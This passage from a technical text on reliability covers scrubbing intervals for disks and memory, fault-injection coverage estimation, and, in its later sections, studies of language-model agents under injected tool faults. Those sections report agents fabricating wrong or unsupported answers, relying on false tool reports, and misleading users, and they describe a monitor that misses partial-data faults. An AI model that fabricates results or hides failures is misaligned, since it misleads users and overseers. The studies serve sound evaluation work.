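Damage that causes an immediate loss does lengthen the interval. If the test has the same 1 per cent chance of breaking the pump, and each break costs $15,000, the expected cost of damage is $150 per inspection. This raises k from $50 to $200 and doubles the best interval to 2,000 hours.

Scrubbing a disk means reading all of it at intervals to find and correct latent errors. In *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing*, Oprea and Juels simulated disks on which reading can itself cause errors, and looked for the scrubbing rate that minimised the fraction of time a 500-gigabyte drive had undetected errors. When reading and writing caused equal wear and a new group of errors began after every 10¹⁵ bytes on average, the best steady rate was about one full pass a day, the highest they allowed. The best rate fell to one pass every ten days when errors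 began after every 10¹⁴ bytes, and to one pass every six weeks when they began after every 3 × 10¹³ bytes. For the least durable drives, however, it rose again to about one pass every five days.

In the model, the first error in a group triggers others over a period that does not depend on the scrubbing rate. Part of the harm from each error that scrubbing causes is therefore the same however often scrubbing happens, as with the broken pump. This probably explains why slower scrubbing was sometimes better.

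Field evidence for this kind of wear is weak. *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them* (Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, 2010) examined two years of data from five Google clusters, each with more than 50,000 drives. The number of reads or writes did not correlate with the number of latent errors in any cluster. Based on published reports and what manufacturers told them, Schroeder, Damouras and Gill also consider it unlikely that reading has a major effect, though they hesitate to assume that it has none. An operator would need evidence from their own drives before scrubbing them less often to avoid wear. Power use and competition with users' requests are more certain drawbacks of scrubbing.

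### Scrubbing memory

A computer's memory can store each word, a group of perhaps 64 bits, with several check bits. A common type of code uses them to correct one wrong bit per word, but not two. If radiation flips a bit, a program that reads the word still gets the right value, but the stored bit may stay wrong. A second flip in the same word then makes the word uncorrectable. To prevent this, a scrubber reads every word in turn and writes back the corrected value.

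Let U be the rate of flips, or upsets, per word. If they are independent, the number in an interval T has a Poisson distribution with mean UT. The chance of two or more is

1 − (1 + UT) exp(−UT) ≈ (UT)²/2

Dividing by T gives the failure rate per word:

U²T/2

(This counts two flips of the same bit as a failure, although the second would restore the correct value.)

A spacecraft memory with 100 million words and U = 10⁻⁷ per hour has ten upsets an hour. The following table gives the expected number of uncorrectable words in five years.

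| Scrubbing interval | Uncorrectable words in five years |
|---|---|
| Never | about 960 |
| One day | 0.53 |
| One hour | 0.022 |

A code that corrects two flips per word would have a failure rate of U³T²/6. With daily scrubbing, the expected number of uncorrectable words would be about four in ten million, so for this memory the stronger code helps far more than hourly scrubbing.

Scrubbing does not help if a single particle flips two bits of the same word. If one upset in a million did this, it would add 0.44 uncorrectable words over the five years at any scrubbing interval. Going from daily to hourly scrubbing would then reduce the total only from 0.96 to 0.46. A designer could do more by placing the bits of each word far apart on the chip, so that one particle is unlikely to hit two of them.

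*Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2017) discusses scrubbing for programmable chips whose internal circuits are set by the contents of a memory. A single upset in that memory changes the circuit and can produce wrong results until the next scrub. The paper models blind scrubbing, which rewrites the memory from a protected copy without first checking for errors and can repair any number of upsets. Engineers traditionally scrub these chips at intervals of milliseconds, but this uses a lot of power. On deep-space missions with strict power limits, they may have to wait hours or days between scrubs.

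For this reason, designers usually combine scrubbing with redundancy, such as three copies of the circuit and a voter. If each copy suffers 0.001 harmful upsets per hour and the chip is scrubbed daily, each copy is wrong about LT/2 = 1.2 per cent of the time. If the copies fail independently, at least two of the three are wrong about (LT)² = 0.06 per cent of the time. Scrubbing ten times as often reduces the first figure tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

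### Unreadable sectors on disks

A latent sector error makes a sector, a small block of a disk, unreadable. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives*, studied 1.53 million drives used by customers of the storage company NetApp. They found that the errors are not independent and tend to cluster on the disk and in time. According to a summary by Schroeder and colleagues, 3.45 per cent of the drives developed such errors during the 32-month study. Scrubbing, typically every two weeks, found more than 60 per cent of the errors before an application tried to read the sector.

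These figures allow a rough estimate of how much scrubbing protects a disk array with seven data drives and one check drive. To rebuild a failed drive, the array reads all seven remaining drives. If nothing had read them for 32 months, the chance of finding at least one unreadable sector would be about 22 per cent, assuming that the drives are independent. The field data imply a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ affected drives per drive-hour, so scrubbing every two weeks lowers the chance to about 0.18 per cent.

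That is still nearly four times the chance that a second drive fails during a six-hour rebuild, which is 0.05 per cent for drives with a mean life of ten years. However, an unreadable sector may destroy only part of one file, while a second drive failure can destroy everything. An operator who regards any loss as unacceptable should scrub more often, about every four days, to make the two chances equal.

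The estimate uses the number of affected drives, not the number of errors, because errors come in bursts. Schroeder and colleagues analysed about 47,000 of the drives that had developed errors. In the year after their first error, 55 to 85 per cent of these drives, depending on the model, had all their errors within a single two-week period. The usual assumption that errors arrive independently at a constant rate fitted the data poorly.

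The right L for the square-root rule is therefore the rate of bursts. A scratch that makes 20 sectors unreadable at once leaves the disk with hidden errors for no longer than a scratch that damages one. An engineer who counted the 20 errors separately would overestimate L by a factor of 20 and scrub about 4.5 times too often.

Bursts have the opposite effect on codes like the one for memory, where they make the formula U²T/2 underestimate the failure rate. Schroeder and colleagues tested a scheme that adds one check sector to each group of data sectors on the same disk, so that the disk can restore one bad sector per group. For practical group sizes, about a quarter of the affected drives had at least one group with multiple bad sectors. In more than 90 per cent of the eight-sector groups with multiple errors, the first two errors surfaced within two weeks of each other. One event probably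 caused both, in which case no scrub could have repaired the first before the second occurred.

Because errors cluster, a system can also find them sooner without reading more data. Sequential scrubbing reads a disk from beginning to end. Staggered scrubbing, which Oprea and Juels propose, divides the disk into regions of, say, 128 megabytes and reads the first megabyte of each, then the second megabyte of each, and so on. If a scratch ruined a whole region, sequential scrubbing every two weeks would take seven days on average to find it, while staggered scrubbing would take little more than an hour.

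Real bursts are usually much smaller. When Schroeder and colleagues simulated staggered scrubbing with the field data, it shortened the mean detection delay by 10 to 20 per cent for scrubs every one to two weeks. They knew when the system detected each error but not when the error began. When they assumed that errors found in the same two weeks had begun independently, the gain fell to between 2 and 5 per cent, but the strong clustering makes that assumption unlikely. Immediately reading the area around a detected error gave almost no improvement, because a sequential scrub would soon have reached that area.

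In simulations by Oprea and Juels, the scrubbing rate mattered more than the order. Their best strategy combined staggering with a rate that rose after each detected error. It reduced the fraction of time with hidden errors by at most 30 per cent compared with sequential scrubbing at the best steady rate. It improved on common fixed schedules, which ranged from every two days to every month, by a factor of two to twenty. These figures are based on drives from the 2000s and depend on how much wear reading causes, so an operator of newer disks would need to measure the error rate again.

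### Faulty repairs and extra check drives

Finding an error does not help if the repair makes matters worse. Mann and colleagues, who gave the previous section's example of a technician replacing the wrong drive, also calculated how such mistakes affect larger arrays. Even a small chance of a mistake increased the probability of losing data within five years by several orders of magnitude, and by as many as ten in arrays with more check drives.

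An array with several check drives loses data only after a series of failures, and a mistake can cause any of them after the first. With ten surviving drives, a mean drive life of ten years and a six-hour repair, the chance that another drive fails before the repair is finished is about 0.07 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a mistake is 73 times as large. An array with five check drives loses data only after five more failures follow the first, so mistakes make data loss about two billion (73⁵) times as likely.

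Since servicing carries this risk, Mann and colleagues considered doing it less often. In their model, increasing the mean repair time from three hours to a week made data loss much more likely, especially in arrays with many drives. Each failed drive led to the same expected number of mistakes however long the technician took to arrive, so waiting only gave other drives more time to fail.

When they added latent sector errors and a 5 per cent chance of mistakes, data loss became up to 14 orders of magnitude more likely than in a model with neither. They concluded that adding a check drive helps far more than scrubbing more often. Scrubbing made a visible difference to their results only when it took place every hour.

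The model assumes that every drive develops a new sector error every two days, based on a manufacturer's figure of one unreadable bit in 10¹⁴ and a drive that reads continuously at full speed. At that rate a drive would develop nearly 500 errors in 32 months, whereas fewer than 4 per cent of the drives in the NetApp study developed any. At this assumed rate, at least one of eight drives would have a hidden error about half the time if they were scrubbed every six hours on average, and 14 per cent of the time if they were scrubbed every hour. At the field rate, scrubbing every two weeks reduces the chance of a failed rebuild more than a hundredfold. The model therefore greatly underestimates the value of scrubbing, although an extra check drive is still worth adding because it also protects against mistakes and whole-drive failures.

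### Inspections that miss some faults

The NetApp systems scrub with a command that makes the drive check its own sectors without sending the data. Such a check can pass even if the drive has stored the wrong data in a valid form. Mann and colleagues note that drives sometimes deliver wrong data and report it as correct, and that no manufacturer specifies how often this happens.

Even a small gap in an inspection matters if it stays open for the life of the system. Suppose faults occur at L = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test finds 90 per cent of them, and the system remains in use for ten years. The faults that the test can find stay hidden for half a year on average. Their contribution to mean unavailability, the average fraction of time in error, is

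0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 = 3.9 × 10⁻³

The other tenth stay hidden until the system is retired, on average five years later:

0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

One fault in ten therefore accounts for more than half of the total, 8.3 × 10⁻³. The table compares some ways of reducing it.

| Policy | Faults the test can find (× 10⁻³) | Faults it cannot find (× 10⁻³) | Total (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
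| Yearly test that finds 90 per cent | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| The same test every month | 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Yearly test that finds 99 per cent | 4.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Yearly test that finds 90 per cent, replacement after five years | 3.9 | 2.2 | 6.1 |

Testing twelve times as often reduces the unavailability by less than half. The best interval under the square-root rule depends only on the faults that the test can find, so L in the formula becomes 0.9L and the interval gets about 5 per cent longer. If faults that the test cannot find cause much of the unavailability, it is better to improve the test or replace the system sooner than to repeat the same test more often.

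The calculation assumes that the test misses the same kinds of fault every time, for example because it never exercises a particular valve. If each test instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding any given fault, the next test would usually find what the last one missed. The mean delay would then be 0.61 years and the unavailability 5.4 × 10⁻³. An engineer can estimate which assumption is closer to the truth by occasionally following the routine test with a much more thorough one. If the faults found by the thorough test are mostly several years old, the routine test probably can't detect them.

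Bavuso explains that nobody can test a flight computer exhaustively, because failures can put it into a nearly infinite number of states, and that, with a target of 10⁻⁹, even a small chance of a latent fault matters. Bavuso recommends searching for faults constantly, so that the computer never handles two active faults at once.

For the three voting computers in the previous section, the mean time from a fault to the removal of the faulty computer had to be six seconds or less. A check every 12 seconds would just meet this limit if it found every fault and removal were immediate. If one fault in a thousand escaped the check and stayed hidden until an overhaul, on average 500 hours later, the mean delay would rise by half an hour, which is 300 times the limit. Running the same check every second would not reduce this added delay.

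## Measuring coverage by injecting faults

The calculations so far have treated the coverage factor, or the rates behind it, as known. Engineers can estimate coverage by fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce faults into a working system and count how many it detects and handles. This is faster than waiting for real faults. A unit with a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour has a fault about every 14 months, so collecting thirty would take 34 years.

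### From injected faults to an estimate

Arlat and colleagues first define a set of faults to inject and a set of workloads to run while the faults are present. For each experiment they draw one fault and one workload at random, ideally with the frequencies expected in service. They inject the fault, observe the system for a fixed time, and classify the result by whether the fault produced an error, whether the system detected the error, and whether service stayed correct. Then they reset the system and draw again.

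If the system handles s of n injected faults, the estimate of coverage is

c = s/n

with a standard error of sqrt(c(1 − c)/n). This formula fails when the system handles every fault, because it then gives a coverage of exactly 1 and a standard error of zero. The useful question in that case is how large the uncovered share u = 1 − c could be without producing a miss. The chance of no miss in n injections is (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit

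u ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05. Showing that coverage exceeds 0.9999 therefore takes about 30,000 injections without a miss. With one miss the 3 becomes 4.7, so the engineers need about 47,000 injections. With two misses they need about 63,000.

For the three voting computers discussed earlier, the chance of a first fault on a ten-hour flight is about 0.003. To keep the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹, the system can mishandle at most one first fault in three million. Demonstrating this would take nine million injections with every fault handled correctly. At five minutes per injection, that would take about 86 years on one test machine.

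When engineers find a miss, they normally correct the flaw that caused it. They then have to start the count again, because the earlier experiments tested the system as it was before the correction.

### Weighting the faults

Suppose 90 per cent of real faults have a coverage of 0.999 and the other 10 per cent have a coverage of 0.90. The true coverage is

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.989

An engineer who injected both kinds of fault equally often and took the unweighted average would estimate coverage at 0.950. For the repaired pair of units, this estimate would lower the calculated upper limit on the mean time to failure from about 460,000 hours to about 99,000.

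The engineer can inject both kinds of fault equally often, as long as they then weight the results by how common each kind is in service. This method is called stratified sampling. In this example, an equal split is close to the best one because it puts half the injections into the rare kind, which causes over 90 per cent of the misses. It gives the same standard error as random sampling with about a third as many injections.

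When engineers divide a workload into parts and average the coverage of each, they have to weight each part by its share of the errors, which can differ from its share of running time. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that weighting by running time can give the wrong coverage. Suppose a program spends half its time on easy requests, where it errs once in 1,000 and its checker catches 99 per cent of the errors. It spends the other half on hard requests, where it errs once in 100 and the checker catches 90 per cent. Weighting by time gives a coverage of 0.945, but ten of every eleven errors occur on hard requests, so the true coverage is 0.908. If the checker did better on hard requests than on easy ones, weighting by time would give too low a figure.

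Engineers also have to choose when to inject each fault. Constantinescu (1994), in *Estimation of coverage probabilities for dependability validation of fault-tolerant computing systems*, samples in three stages from a space of system inputs, injection times and fault locations, and derives confidence intervals for the result. Sampling in stages saves work because many injections can share one input, but those injections tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than independent ones. If there are 100 injections per input and the correlation between their results is 0.05, then 10,000 injections carry only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and a simple standard error based on all 10,000 would be too small.

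### Inactive faults and early endings

Some injected faults stay dormant for the whole experiment. Suppose half do, and the system handles 90 per cent of the active ones. Counting the dormant faults as successes gives a coverage of 0.95, and leaving them out gives 0.90. A reliability model can use either 0.95 with the rate of faults or 0.90 with the rate of errors. Using 0.95 with the rate of errors would halve the predicted number of failures.

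The length of the observation matters as well. Arlat and colleagues estimate the coverage curve described earlier as

C(t) = N(t)/n

where N(t) is the number of faults handled within time t of injection. Stopping early can therefore only underestimate the final coverage. Suppose the system never detects 10 per cent of errors and detects the rest after an exponential delay with a mean of 5 minutes. If each experiment ends after 10 minutes, the measured coverage is 0.78 instead of 0.90. The mean delay among the detected errors is 3.4 minutes instead of 5, so the detector looks less thorough and faster than it is. A curve that is still rising when the experiments end is a sign that they ended too early.

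The bias is reversed when success means only that the system has not failed yet, because an error still latent at the end of the experiment looks like one the system tolerated. Arlat and colleagues observed errors that the system apparently tolerated without detecting them, and pointed out that counting these as misses gives a pessimistic estimate.

### The Delta-4 experiments

Arlat and colleagues tested a system from Delta-4, a European project that built a fault-tolerant computer network. The system had four nodes, each with a host computer and a network controller. A controller that detected an error in itself had to disconnect its node, and the other three nodes had to keep working. The team injected faults into the controller of one node by forcing the pins of 86 chips to 0 or 1, up to three pins at a time. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or nearly 70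 days of testing. Sensors that measured electric current showed that 93 per cent of the faults became active.

With early versions of the controller and its communication software, the network tolerated 85.0 per cent of active faults. Corrections to the software raised this to 90.3 per cent. With a controller that had duplicated circuits and ran still later software, the network tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 active faults, or 99.55 per cent. Partial tests of the later software on the old controller showed no significant change, so most of the last improvement came from the hardware.

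The 95 per cent limits on the final coverage are 99.34 and 99.70 per cent. With 18 misses, the 3 in 3/n becomes 26.7, and 26.7/4,019 is 0.66 per cent, which gives the lower limit. In 13 of the 18 misses, the fault disconnected one healthy node along with the faulty one, and in the other five it disconnected all four nodes.

Arlat and colleagues then put these figures into a Markov chain. If the loss of any healthy node counts as a system failure, the network lasts about 500 times as long as a single node, with limits of 400 and 800. If the network can carry on with two nodes, it lasts about 2,000 times as long, with limits of 800 and 4,000. The second range is wider because it depends on only five events.

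Both results also depend on faults in the host computers, which the experiments did not inject. In the chain, these faults cause nine in ten node failures, and voting among the hosts is assumed to cover all of them. If one host fault in a thousand brought down the network, the factor of 500 would drop below 200, and further injections into the controllers would not detect the problem.

### When injected faults differ from real ones

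Popov and Strigini argue that coverage is not a property of a detector alone, because it also depends on which faults occur and what the system is doing at the time. They contrast two uses of fault injection. To test a computer's resistance to cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. Faults then come more often, but they are of the same kinds as in service, so the estimate should carry over. (The radiation must not be so strong that a second particle often strikes while the system is handling the effects of the first.)

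There is no such argument for software bugs. Engineers don't know which bugs remain in a program, and its chance of tolerating an inserted bug may have nothing to do with its chance of tolerating a real one. In principle the coverage in service could be anything from 0 to 1, though Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely. Injecting bugs that are common in practice is not enough, because their proportions can still be wrong. Popov and Strigini quote Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), who developed estimators for stratified injection, as writing that without knowing how faults and system activities are distributed, "one cannot make any meaningful statement about the coverage factor of a system".

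Popov and Strigini see no general reason to believe that fault injection ranks competing products correctly when its absolute coverage figures are wrong. Suppose product A handles 99 per cent of crashes and 50 per cent of wrong results, while product B handles 90 per cent of each. If nine in ten injected faults cause crashes and the rest cause wrong results, A's measured coverage is 0.94 and B's is 0.90. If crashes and wrong results are equally common in service, A's coverage there is about 0.75, well below B's 0.90.

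They accept that fault injection helps find flaws in recovery mechanisms, as it did in Delta-4. But they want anyone who extrapolates a coverage estimate from injection to explain why it should hold in service, and they call for comparing such estimates with measurements from real operation.

### Breaking an agent's tools

A language-model agent depends on tools such as databases, web services and command lines. Experimenters can put software between the agent and a tool to return an error message, cut a table short or change a number.

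In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, including travel booking and file management, with at most one injected fault per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the fault-free runs in which the tool call had succeeded. If they were equally prone to false alarms in the faulty runs, the wrong value itself alerted them in about 44 per cent of the runs in which they would not have raised a false alarm. Telling two of the models to check every tool result did not raise their detection rates.

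Recovery is harder to measure because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulty run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed 63.3 per cent of the time. When a wrong value was injected, agreement was 60.4 per cent, which is within normal variation, so treating this figure as a coverage of 0.60 would count differences that occur even without the fault. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9 per cent. The comparison covers the state of files, bookings and the like, so it misses false numbers that the agent only passed on to the user.

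Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers instead. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulty runs. An agent could give the correct answer, report honestly that it had failed, or fabricate, that is, assert a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The table gives percentages of runs for three of the fault types.

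| Injected fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |
| Partial data | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |
| All nine types | 45.6 | 37.1 | 17.3 |

An honest failure resembles the safe shutdown in Johnson's model of a single unit. Overall coverage is 0.46 if only correct answers count as recovery, and 0.83 if the aim is to avoid misleading the user, since honest failures then count too. This choice also changes which faults look worst. Agents almost never recovered from a denied permission, but they misled the user about as rarely in that case as after a timeout. When they received partial data, they usually carried on as if it were complete.

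Correct answers ranged from 18.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to 67.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. The strongest model in the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, only graded the answers, so the leading agents of 2026 may do better. The type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did, so the overall figures depend on the mix of faults the experimenters chose. If the faults in an operator's logs were 70 per cent timeouts, 20 per cent partial data and 10 per cent denied permissions, the rates in the table would imply correct answers in 51 per cent of faulty runs and fabrication in 19 per cent. Partial data would cause about two-fifths of the fabrications.

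Recovery also depends on what the agent is allowed to do about a fault. In the main experiment, Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent.

Inactive faults are common in these experiments because the agent decides which tools to call. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, while Kaynar and colleagues kept such runs. Of their 324 runs with partial data, 17 never reached the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the table had only one row. About 124 of the 324 runs ended in fabrication. If all of these were among the 223 runs in which the agent received damaged data, the fabrication rate for those runs would be 56 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for all 324.

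An extra detector can miss most of the hardest faults. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's answers with the tools' outputs and sent it corrections. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent with partial data. The monitor began intervening only after a visible error, and a shortened table produces no such error.

Injected faults can be used to train agents as well as test them. Kraishan reports that Vuddanti and colleagues (2025) raised recovery from about 24 to about 90 per cent this way in *PALADIN*. They injected execution errors, so the improvement may not extend to wrong values that arrive without an error message.

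### Whether the agent looked in time

An agent can miss a fault because it ignored evidence against a false result or because it never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 1,191 faulty runs on simulated retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it has not. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

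The main analysis of this fault covers 141 runs by five agents. In 57 of them the agent saw the unchanged reservation before it first used the false report, and in 40 of those it did not rely on the report. In the other 84 runs it saw the reservation too late or not at all, and it relied on the report every time. The overall coverage is therefore the product of two probabilities:

(57/141) × (40/57) = 0.28

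One agent looked in time in all 29 of its runs, and another in none of its 30. Whether an agent looked also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the agent reread it in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and relied on the false report in all 115 instead of 76. Coverage measured with the cue would not apply to the same agent without it.

In 27 runs, the agent saw the reservation only after relying on the false report. In 26 of them, it no longer endorsed the report at the end, but it had already acted on it, for example by telling the customer that the flight was changed. He and colleagues therefore measure whether an error was prevented separately from whether the agent later revised its position. They also require separate evidence for any claim that the consequences were repaired.

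A language model can make mistakes when it classifies the runs. One automatic judge was given a description of the injected fault, yet reported that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where human reviewers found that it had not. Kaynar and colleagues found that two judges agreed on the comparison with the correct answer in 94 per cent of runs, but on the detailed type of behaviour in only 67 per cent. Small judging errors matter most when coverage is high. If the true coverage is 0.99 and a judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of successful recoveries, the measured uncovered share is about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

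### Replaying an agent's own mistakes

Tool faults come from outside the agent. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, which tests how agents that operate a computer through its screen handle mistakes that agents make themselves. Experts went through about 1,500 failed runs, located the wrong step behind each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In each test, the software replays the recorded steps through the wrong one and a few more after it, then lets the agent under test take over. The set has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error.

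The table shows, in per cent, how often agents noticed the error at once and how often they finished the task. Jedi-7B is a separate model that finds items on the screen for GPT 5.1. Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-32B to recover from errors.

| Agent | Noticed | Finished after 1 more step | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
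| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 33.9 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |

(There are also results for takeover after no further steps. Bu and colleagues describe that case once as starting just after the wrong step and once as starting from a correct history, so it is unclear whether it includes an error.)

GPT 5.1 noticed about as many errors alone as with Jedi-7B, but it finished far fewer tasks alone. A detection rate would therefore be a poor substitute for coverage here.

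The last three columns approximate r(t), the chance that an error of age t is still repairable. In an ordinary log, late repairs appear only for errors that the agent did not repair earlier, whereas here every error reaches the chosen age. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, the success rate falls by 9 points between one and three steps and by only 3 between three and five. If the recovery window closed at a constant rate, success after five steps would be about 29.5 per cent instead of 33.5. The measured rates probably understate r(t), because an agent can repair the error and still fail the task for another reason. The cases also come only from failed runs, which leaves out mistakes that agents went on to correct. *When to Intervene?* counted 725 recoveries among 1,403 naturally occurring errors, so such mistakes are common.

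### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Injecting tool faults can come close to the radiation test, because an operator can record how often each real tool times out or returns incomplete data and inject faults in those proportions. An agent's own mistakes are more like software bugs. The model that made a mistake usually has to detect it, and whatever caused it to misread one screen may cause it to misread the next. A mistake invented by an experimenter doesn't arise from that weakness, so the agent may detect it more easily.

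Bu and colleagues report such differences. Existing training data contained mostly simple slips that show up at once, such as a click in the wrong place. The agents' real failures more often involved planning or misjudging progress, could take several steps to become visible, and were harder to recover from. In a training experiment, 10,000 of 100,000 examples showed how to correct mistakes, and these mistakes were either human or agents' own. The model trained on agents' mistakes detected 26.6 per cent of the errors in GUI-RobustEval, compared with 17.2 per cent for the model trained on human ones. Their success rates on OSWorld, a general set of computer tasks, were 18.8 and 16.1 per cent. The two sets of examples came from different sources and may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that human mistakes are a poor substitute for an agent's.

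Replaying real mistakes removes only part of the difficulty. The recorded mistakes come from a dozen agents, and the agent under test often has to continue from another agent's mistake, with the history converted into its own format. It may recognise a mistake it would never have made, or be confused by reasoning unlike its own. A more direct test would give each agent its own recorded mistakes at the point where they occurred, and compare its recovery rate with the rate in the original runs, including those in which it recovered.

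## How long language-model agents' errors stay hidden and repairable

Replaying recorded mistakes shows how agents cope from a point the experimenters chose. To learn how long errors last in ordinary runs, researchers read whole trajectories and mark where each error began, where it came to light, and where the agent repaired it, if it did. Several studies from 2026 took this approach, and their results seem to conflict. In one, agents typically had a single step to recover from the error that decided the run, while in another they repaired more than half of their errors without help. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different errors.

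### When errors begin and when recovery ends

*Failure as a Process* covers agents that work through a command line on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks graded by automatic tests of the machine's final state. The agents combine seven models with three scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Of 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, 1,184 failed. In each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), lock-in, and the first visible sign of trouble, if any.

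The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in around step 12 and the median first sign around step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median recovery window was only one step, although the median error and the median lock-in were about five steps apart. Three invented runs show how both figures can be right.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
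| A | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Run A has the earliest error and the latest lock-in. Its long window raises the median lock-in without affecting the median window. *Failure as a Process* also compares two medians when it places the visible signs about ten steps after the decisive error, and only 72 per cent of failed runs had a visible sign at all, so the median delay within a run could be quite different.

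The windows also vary too much in length for one number to describe them. In 39.1 per cent of failed runs, lock-in fell on the same step as the decisive error. The window was three steps or longer in 43.9 per cent of runs and longer than ten steps in 20.2 per cent. These shares imply that about 15 per cent of the windows still open close at each of the two steps after the error, and about 9 per cent at each later step. If 39 per cent of open windows closed at every step, fewer than 1 per cent would last longer than ten steps. The constant lock-in probability b used earlier therefore fits these runs poorly. An analyst would do better to assume two kinds of error, one that locks in immediately and one that stays repairable for about ten steps on average.

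Annotators judge lock-in in hindsight, and repair may still be possible after it. In one run, a GPT-5 agent's command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2, and the agent then built a website in the wrong folder. The annotators put lock-in at step 6. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. A person who read that message could presumably still have moved the pages to the right place.

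A window of one step is therefore weak evidence of how long an outside monitor or a person has to step in. The measured window also depends on detection, because an agent that never checks its work will seem to lock in early even if its errors are easy to fix. Treating these windows as independent of the detection delay in c = P(D < W) would count the same missed detection twice.

### How often agents recover

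The one-step median leaves out every error an agent survived. In 71 per cent of the same study's 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Those recoveries took a median of five steps, so the errors must have stayed repairable for longer than the typical decisive error in a failed run.

*When to Intervene?* covers 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, both successful and failed, on OSWorld's desktop tasks and on websites. An error counts as repaired when the agent has removed the local problem, for example by typing a departure city into the correct field after typing it into the address bar. Agents repaired 725 errors in total, with repair rates of 54.8 per cent on desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent on websites. The median time from error to repair was two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but the slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps respectively.

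These medians cover only repaired errors. On desktop tasks, half of the repairs took two steps or fewer, and those repairs fixed roughly 27 per cent of all errors. Fixing half of all errors would require waiting for all but the slowest tenth of the repairs. On websites, no wait would be long enough to fix half of all errors, because agents repaired fewer than a third of them.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much lower recovery rate in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 fixing reported problems in real software, and 102 analysing biological data. Annotators could identify a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5 per cent of these.

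The rate is lower partly because Rahman and colleagues count recovery only if the agent completes the whole task. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed only 60.0 per cent of tasks even when they had repaired every error in the run. They completed 18.0 per cent when they had repaired only some errors and 20.6 per cent when they had repaired none. Since agents sometimes succeeded without repairing anything, some errors never mattered, and Rahman and colleagues would count such runs as recoveries.

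Rahman and colleagues also define a mistake more strictly. A step must commit the agent to something, be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. By this definition, 23 per cent of their solved terminal runs contained a mistake, whereas 71 per cent of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* recovered from an error. Most of the runs in *Failure as a Process* come from a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also use, so the gap is more likely to come from the definition than from the agents. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9 per cent of successful runs by agents that research questions on the web.

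The overall success rate after a first mistake also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents went on to solve 72 per cent of the software tasks but only 19 per cent of the terminal tasks, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. About three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs. If software and terminal runs had been equally common, the overall rate would have been about 46 per cent instead of 30.5, with no change in the agents' behaviour.

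### Runs that end too soon

In *When to Intervene?*, an error that the agent has not repaired by the end of the run counts as unrepaired, even if it began in the last few steps. Suppose agents make 100 errors and repair 30 of them in the next step. The runs containing 40 of the others then end. Of the remaining 30 errors, agents repair 10 one step later. A simple count gives a recovery rate of 40 per cent. But if we divide the repairs at each step by the errors that agents still had a chance to repair, the probability of repair within two steps is

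1 − (70/100) × (20/30) = 0.53

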